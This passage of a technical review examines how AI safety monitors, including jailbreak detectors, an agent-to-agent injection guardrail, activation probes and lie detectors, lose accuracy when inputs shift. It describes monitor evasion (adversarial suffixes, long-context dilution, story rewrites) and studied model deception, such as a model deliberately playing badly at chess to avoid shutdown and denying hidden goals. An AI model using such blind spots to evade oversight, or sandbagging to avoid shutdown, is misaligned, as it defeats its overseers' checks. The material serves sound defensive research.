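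For MTK and the linear probe, part of the explanation is that their benign examples included 300 Dolly prompts. The researchers removed these from the calibration set, but the remaining Dolly prompts still resembled them and received low scores, which made the threshold too low for other benign prompts. Perplexity doesn't use the benign examples, so they can't explain its result. MTK had a lower FPR when its threshold was set on equally small samples of ToxicChat, so the small size of the calibration set isn't the explanation.

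Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though the transfer was still inexact. This supports calibrating on real users' prompts, as Anthropic did with WildChat.

A modest change in benign scores is enough to produce false-positive rates like MTK's. Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and all of them rise by the same amount in the new setting. With the threshold fixed, the new FPR is:

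| FPR when set | Scores rise by 0.5 | Scores rise by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.6% | 25.9% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.8% |

The same shift in scores multiplies the false positive rate (FPR) by more when the threshold is stricter. If scores on benign inputs are normally distributed, raising them all by one standard deviation multiplies an FPR of 5% by about five and an FPR of 0.1% by about 18. Real scores may not be normally distributed, but a developer who aims for an FPR of 0.1% could still see larger increases than the fivefold ones measured at 5%.

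### What recalibration costs

When Tehabsim and colleagues set the thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts instead, MTK's FPR on other ToxicChat prompts was between 3.2% and 5.4%. The higher thresholds also caught fewer attacks. MTK's average detection rate over 12 families of jailbreak fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama 2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama 3. The other detectors mostly lost ground too:

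| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 95.4% → 70.5% | 88.0% → 68.3% | 76.5% → 50.6% | 76.5% → 40.3% |
| GradSafe | 77.5% → 69.7% | 85.6% → 64.6% | 75.4% → 35.0% | 74.4% → 41.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 62.0% → 48.8% | 13.1% → 8.5% | 3.7% → 9.4% | 77.2% → 52.9% |
| Perplexity | 34.3% → 25.2% | 28.6% → 23.3% | 35.7% → 21.3% | 22.6% → 12.1% |

The only improvement was for HiddenDetect on Mistral, where the old threshold had been too strict. In the other cases, the detection rates measured with Dolly thresholds were higher partly because the detectors were raising more false alarms than intended. A developer who reported those rates alongside the intended FPR of 5% would mislead readers, because the detectors exceeded that FPR at the Dolly thresholds.

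Detection also varied widely between kinds of attack, which the averages don't show. SAA attacks combine a fixed template with a suffix optimised to defeat the model's refusals. On Llama 2, MTK ranked these attacks well, with an AUROC of 0.942, but it caught only 11.4% of them at the recalibrated threshold. Lowering the threshold until the FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6% would have caught all of them. A tiny change in the threshold had such a large effect because the SAA prompts had very similar scores.

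At a target FPR of 1%, the linear probe on Llama 3 had the highest average detection rate of any internal detector, at 41.6%. MTK's rates ranged from 12.5% to 36.9%. The attacks were all published ones, and the attackers did not try to evade the detectors.

### New templates for legitimate requests

In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) tested DonkeyRail, a guardrail that failed even after calibration on realistic tasks. DonkeyRail is meant to stop malicious instructions from spreading between AI agents, for example when an email assistant copies an instruction into its reply and another assistant obeys it. It measures how much the reply's wording overlaps with the records the assistant retrieved, and raises an alarm if the overlap is high. The overlap is also high when an assistant quotes an email at its user's request, so authorised copying is an interfering feature.

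At its default threshold, DonkeyRail had a false positive rate of 1.9% on its original test set. Xiao collected 192 new legitimate replies from each of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. Half of the tasks called for quoting text or reusing a template, and the rest called for paraphrases and ordinary acknowledgements. DonkeyRail flagged 36.5% of Luna's replies and 51.0% of Sol's, nearly all of them from the quotation and template tasks. Real email probably involves less copying, so these overall rates aren't estimates of DonkeyRail's false positive rate in use.

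Xiao also set a new threshold for each model, using 192 other legitimate replies and allowing at most three alarms. None of those calibration replies raised an alarm. On the test replies, which used new request templates and new formats for the retrieved records, the guardrail flagged 15 of Luna's (7.8%) and 69 of Sol's (35.9%).

A test of 192 independent replies with no false alarms limits the false positive rate (FPR) to 1.5%. But these replies came from only 24 request templates, and with 24 independent trials the limit is 11.7%. Clustering by template could therefore explain Luna's FPR of 7.8%, but Sol's 35.9% is well above that limit, which indicates that the two sets of tasks really differed. An earlier experiment used the same templates for calibration and test replies and had no false alarms on the test replies. In the later experiment, Xiao changed both the templates and the record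 formats, so the separate effect of each is unknown.

The new threshold also made the guardrail almost useless. Of 19 replies by Luna that caused two later agents to follow the planted instruction, the default threshold caught 11 and the new one caught 1. Further recalibration wouldn't help much, because the guardrail separated these replies from legitimate ones with an AUROC of only 0.64. In the earlier experiment, the AUROC was 0.41, slightly worse than chance.

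The guardrail's original AUROC was 0.998, but the labels used to calculate it recorded whether a text contained a particular role-play phrase, and none of Luna's replies did. The AUROC therefore measured how well the guardrail detected one known attack, and was not evidence that it would detect instructions that spread with different wording.

Xiao also found a mistake in the published error rates for all 21 versions of the classifier. The original code estimated the rates by interpolating between thresholds instead of counting errors at the threshold in use. For one version, the reported FPR was 50.0%, while counting gave 1.5%. Compared with that published figure, almost any new setting would have looked like an improvement.

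### Thresholds with room to spare

Some thresholds have kept error rates within their limits because the rates started well below them. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety layer for medical summaries written by language models. The layer marks sentences in the patient's record that seem important and are missing from the summary, so that a clinician can check them. It controls the missed-detection rate, which is the average share of real omissions in a document that it fails to mark.

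The researchers set the thresholds to keep this share below 15% with 95% confidence. Meeting a limit with that much confidence requires a margin, and the actual miss rates on the same kind of document were between 2.1% and 10.3%. They then applied the thresholds from each of five data sets to the other four without recalibrating. Each row below shows where they set the thresholds, and each column where they applied them:

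| Thresholds set on | Consultations | Hospital stays | X-ray reports | Discharge records | Research articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 5.2% | 5.2% | 0.4% | 4.6% | 5.5% |
| Hospital stays | 7.9% | 10.3% | 0.4% | 6.5% | 6.7% |
| X-ray reports | 10.4% | 5.9% | 2.1% | 5.7% | 11.1% |
| Discharge records | 9.5% | 15.5% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| Research articles | 8.3% | 11.6% | 0.4% | 7.1% | 7.4% |

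The miss rate stayed within the 15% limit in 19 of the 20 transfers and was 15.5% in the other. However, the rates were not stable. With thresholds from X-ray reports, the miss rate rose from 2.1% to 11.1% on research articles, a fivefold increase about as large as MTK's worst. The results look much better than those for jailbreak detectors because the limit here was seven times the starting rate, whereas the jailbreak detectors started at their limit of 5%.

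Such a margin requires marking a large share of the text. The thresholds that achieved these miss rates on the data sets they were set for marked between 26% and 72% of the sentences in the source documents. A clinician who is already reading the record might accept that, but a chatbot that blocked a quarter of its traffic would be unusable.

A safety monitor that has to limit false alarms needs its margin in the other direction, which makes it miss more attacks. For instance, a developer whose limit is a 5% false alarm rate could set the threshold for 1%. On Llama 2, this would lower MTK's average detection rate from 57.0% to 12.5%. Whether a margin is practical therefore depends on how well the monitor separates attacks from other inputs.

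A second part of the system, which marks unsupported sentences in the summary, had a smaller margin below its error limit. Its guarantee limits the probability that a summary contains an unmarked unsupported sentence to 15%, on average over calibration sets and without the extra 95% confidence requirement. On discharge records, the probability was 12.7% with ordinary calibration. It rose to 17.5%, above the limit, when Bedi and colleagues calibrated on short records and tested on long ones.

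A longer summary can contain more unsupported sentences, so the layer is more likely to miss at least one. If each unsupported sentence has a 5% chance of being missed, the chance of missing at least one is 14% in a summary with three and 26% in a summary with six. The layer could therefore exceed its limit on longer summaries even if it judged each sentence just as well.

### From short prompts to long ones

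Length is a larger problem for activation probes, which have to combine scores from every token into one. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their Gemini probes, and set all the thresholds, without any long prompts. They then tested the probes on prompts padded with whole code repositories. The benign ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens, whereas the short attacks in their data had fewer than 10,000. The results depended on how the probe combined its scores:

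| How the probe combines scores | Short benign prompts flagged | Long benign prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Weighted average (attention) | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Highest moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Highest single tokens, 20 sets of weights | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
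| Highest ten-token window (selected probe) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |

Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens dilutes an attack in a long prompt. Suppose the probe scores each of the 200 tokens in a harmful request at +5 and every other token at −1, and raises an alarm when the average is above 0. The average is +2 in a 400-token prompt, which triggers the alarm, but almost exactly −1 in a 900,000-token prompt, so the probe misses the attack.

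Taking the highest score avoids the dilution but lets any single token cause a false alarm. If each benign token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of passing the threshold, a 1,000-token prompt would cause a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so the real effect of length would be smaller, but it explains why these probes flag so many long prompts.

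The selected probe computes a weighted average over each ten-token window and takes the highest. This reduces the influence of a single stray token, but a harmful request can still fill a window. The probe's false positive rate rose only from 0.7% to 1.2%. The researchers selected this design after comparing many on the same test data, so its result may be somewhat optimistic, but the differences from the simpler designs are far too large for selection alone to explain.

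Training on long prompts also solved the problem. A probe with attention weights trained this way flagged 1.2% of long benign prompts and missed 1.3% of long attacks, but training cost 22 times as much. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, worked on long prompts without any special training. It flagged 0.7% of long benign prompts and missed 6.1% of long attacks, compared with 0.3% and 8.6% for short ones. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55% of long attacks but only 11% of short ones.

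Solving the problem of length didn't make the selected probe robust to other changes. It missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, even though its training data included such attacks. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, the probe missed 42% of them.

### New kinds of lie

The results for deception probes with thresholds set to allow a 1% false positive rate on ordinary chat don't show how well a detector works on lies unlike those in its training data. One suspected cause of poor transfer is *off-policy* training data, meaning text that the monitored model did not write. A detector trained on such data might learn to recognize text that is unfamiliar to the model instead of lies. If so, training on the model's own (*on-policy*) lies should help.

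*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, tested whether lie detectors' error rates carry over from one setting to another. The researchers collected lies from open models in 12 settings. In one, the model deliberately chose a bad chess move because its instructions said it would be shut down for playing too well. In another, it picked an answer because it was marked with a star, then gave an unrelated justification. The researchers found most candidate lies by comparing a model's answer under pressure with its answer to a neutral question, then used GPT-5 to remove doubtful cases.

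Researchers fine-tuned models from Google's Gemma 3 family to say whether a transcript contained a lie. Unlike training a probe, fine-tuning changes the language model itself. Each detector was trained on half of the lie types and tested on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types in the training data, but it was only 0.70 to 0.75 on the new types, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning.

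These figures measure only ranking, so the study doesn't show how the FPR at a fixed threshold would change. But no threshold would work well at an AUROC of 0.75. If both groups of scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a detector with that AUROC would catch about 8% of lies at an FPR of 1%.

The detectors transferred best between settings that looked alike. A detector trained on false denials of ability in an ASCII task also worked on the deliberate chess mistakes, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the detectors learned the surface form of each setting. A detector for sycophancy, for example, could do well by recognising agreement with the user.

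Unreliable labels may account for some of the gap. GPT-5 changed about a quarter of the original labels, and the researchers say they find even the final ones difficult to trust. Systematic label errors could explain why the AUROC was 0.95 on some lie types and 0.75 on others. If the labels wrongly counted most changes of answer as lies in one setting, a detector could learn that rule, score well there and fail elsewhere. Random errors can't easily explain the difference, because they would lower the AUROC on all lie types.

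The study shows that on-policy data isn't enough to make a lie detector generalize. Mixing data sets didn't improve transfer either, and most of the improvement came within the first 400 training examples. Yet the largest model, Qwen3-235B, identified its own lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 through prompting alone, so a narrow fine-tuned detector may be a poor substitute for a more capable model.

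### A larger collection of falsehoods

*Telling FIBS* reports much better transfer from training data that was almost entirely off-policy. The FIBS data set has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and half of them contain a statement that contradicts something established earlier in the conversation. The researchers built about three quarters of the transcripts by adding a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" to an existing example, followed by a true or false reply. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, but this relies on another language model's judgement.

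They tested the probes on agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, secret instructions to do something else as well. After each action, they inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything its user hadn't asked for. The score was the difference between the probe's readings for the answers "Yes" and "No". The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena benchmark and 0.980 on BashArena. The best monitors that read only the agent's actions had AUROCs of 0.977 and 0.976.

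The benign cases included the steps that an agent with secret instructions took before acting on them. A probe that detected only the presence of such instructions would have wrongly flagged those steps, so this test is harder than earlier ones that compared honest and deceptive instructions. However, the benign cases also included every step from the honest runs, which such a probe could still have classified correctly.

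On BashArena, the researchers used a more specific question that mentioned a hidden side task, because the general questions produced false positives on long runs. A developer who didn't know what kind of misconduct to expect couldn't write such a question. The AUROCs also don't show whether one threshold would have worked on both benchmarks.

One test used a fixed threshold, set on data like that used in training. Two fine-tuned versions of a model both denied having a certain hidden goal, and only one was telling the truth. The probe caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials. A text monitor couldn't have told the true and false denials apart because their wording was the same.

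The two denials came from different versions of the model, and an unrelated difference between them could have affected the scores. A separate test compared a model's true hidden goal with other goals and reached an AUROC of up to 0.997, which makes that explanation less likely. Still, an FPR of 3% is 30 times the 0.1% that Anthropic aimed for on WildChat.

It isn't clear why these probes transferred when the fine-tuned detectors didn't. The FIBS labels are cleaner, the data set is larger, and some of the monitored models are far more capable. The target is also narrower, because it covers only statements the model believes to be false, whether or not it meant to mislead. No experiment has varied these factors separately. Together, the two studies suggest that some of these factors matter more than whether the training text is on-policy.

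More FIBS data improved transfer. At every dataset size, the researchers drew equally from all 28 sources, so they measured the benefit of more examples of the same kinds, not of more variety. Experiments that added a missing kind of input, such as restyled replies, benchmark-style user prompts or long contexts, are better evidence that variety helps.

Adding a missing kind of attack can also harm detection of the others. In one experiment, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious examples with prompts built like SAA attacks. On Llama 3, the detection rate for SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, but the average for the other 11 families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the rate for SAA fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and the average for the others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. A developer who adds examples of a new attack therefore has to retest the old ones.

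### Ranking, thresholds and cross-sensitivity

The studies differ in what they changed and in what they held fixed:

| Monitor | Change tested | Where the threshold was set | Error rate at that threshold | AUROC after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak detectors | Curated to real-user prompts | 200 curated prompts | FPR from 5% to between 2.6% and 30.4% | 0.91–0.96 for MTK |
| Similarity guardrail | New request templates and record formats | 192 legitimate replies | FPR from 0% to 7.8% and 35.9% | 0.64 for Luna |
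| Medical omissions | New kinds of document | One kind of document | Misses within 15% in 19 of 20 transfers | – |
| Selected Gemini probe | Short to long prompts | Prompts without long contexts | FPR from 0.7% to 1.2% | – |
| Fine-tuned lie detectors | New types of lie | No threshold | – | 0.70–0.75 |
| FIBS probes, agents | Built examples to agents at work | No threshold for these AUROCs | – | 0.98–0.99 |
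| FIBS probes, hidden goals | Built examples to hidden-goal denials | Data like the training data | FPR 3%, with 94% of lies caught | 0.995 |

A change in scores can greatly increase the FPR while having little or no effect on ranking. In the example with normally distributed scores, suppose target cases average three standard deviations above benign ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.98. If benign scores rise by one standard deviation and target scores stay the same, the AUROC falls only to 0.92, but an FPR of 5% rises to 26%. If target scores also rise by one standard deviation, the AUROC stays at 0.98 and the FPR is still 26%.

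AUROC in the new setting is therefore useful for deciding what to do next. MTK ranked most attacks well, so recalibrating on new benign data could restore its FPR with a known loss in detection. The similarity guardrail and the fine-tuned lie detectors ranked their new cases poorly and would need a different score or different training. The results for lies also show that a detector may rank cases poorly when its target takes a new form.

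An error rate can change between settings because the monitor responds more strongly to some feature in the new setting or because the feature is more common there. These studies rarely separate the two causes. Measuring cross-sensitivity with the same matched edits in both settings would distinguish them, but none of these studies does this with an unchanged monitor.

Kramár and colleagues made the long benign prompts for Gemini by adding code to requests from the short set, so the prompts are close to matched edits. The change in false positive rate therefore mostly measures the response to the added code. But they measured it in only one setting, so it doesn't show whether the response would be the same for long legal documents or novels.

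The nearest thing to a repeated measurement comes from the SAA attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues built 850 different harmful requests with the SAA template and suffix, then removed only the suffix. These are MTK's detection rates at thresholds set on real users' prompts:

| Model | With suffix | Suffix removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 11.2% | 93.5% |
| Llama 3 | 0.7% | 96.9% |
| Mistral | 99.9% | 99.5% |
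| Vicuna | 1.8% | 6.7% |

The suffix hid almost every request from the detector on Llama 3 and made practically no difference on Mistral. MTK was fitted separately to each model, so the comparison doesn't test a single monitor on both models. But a developer who had measured the response only on Mistral would have concluded that the suffix was harmless, and then missed more than 99% of these attacks on Llama 3.
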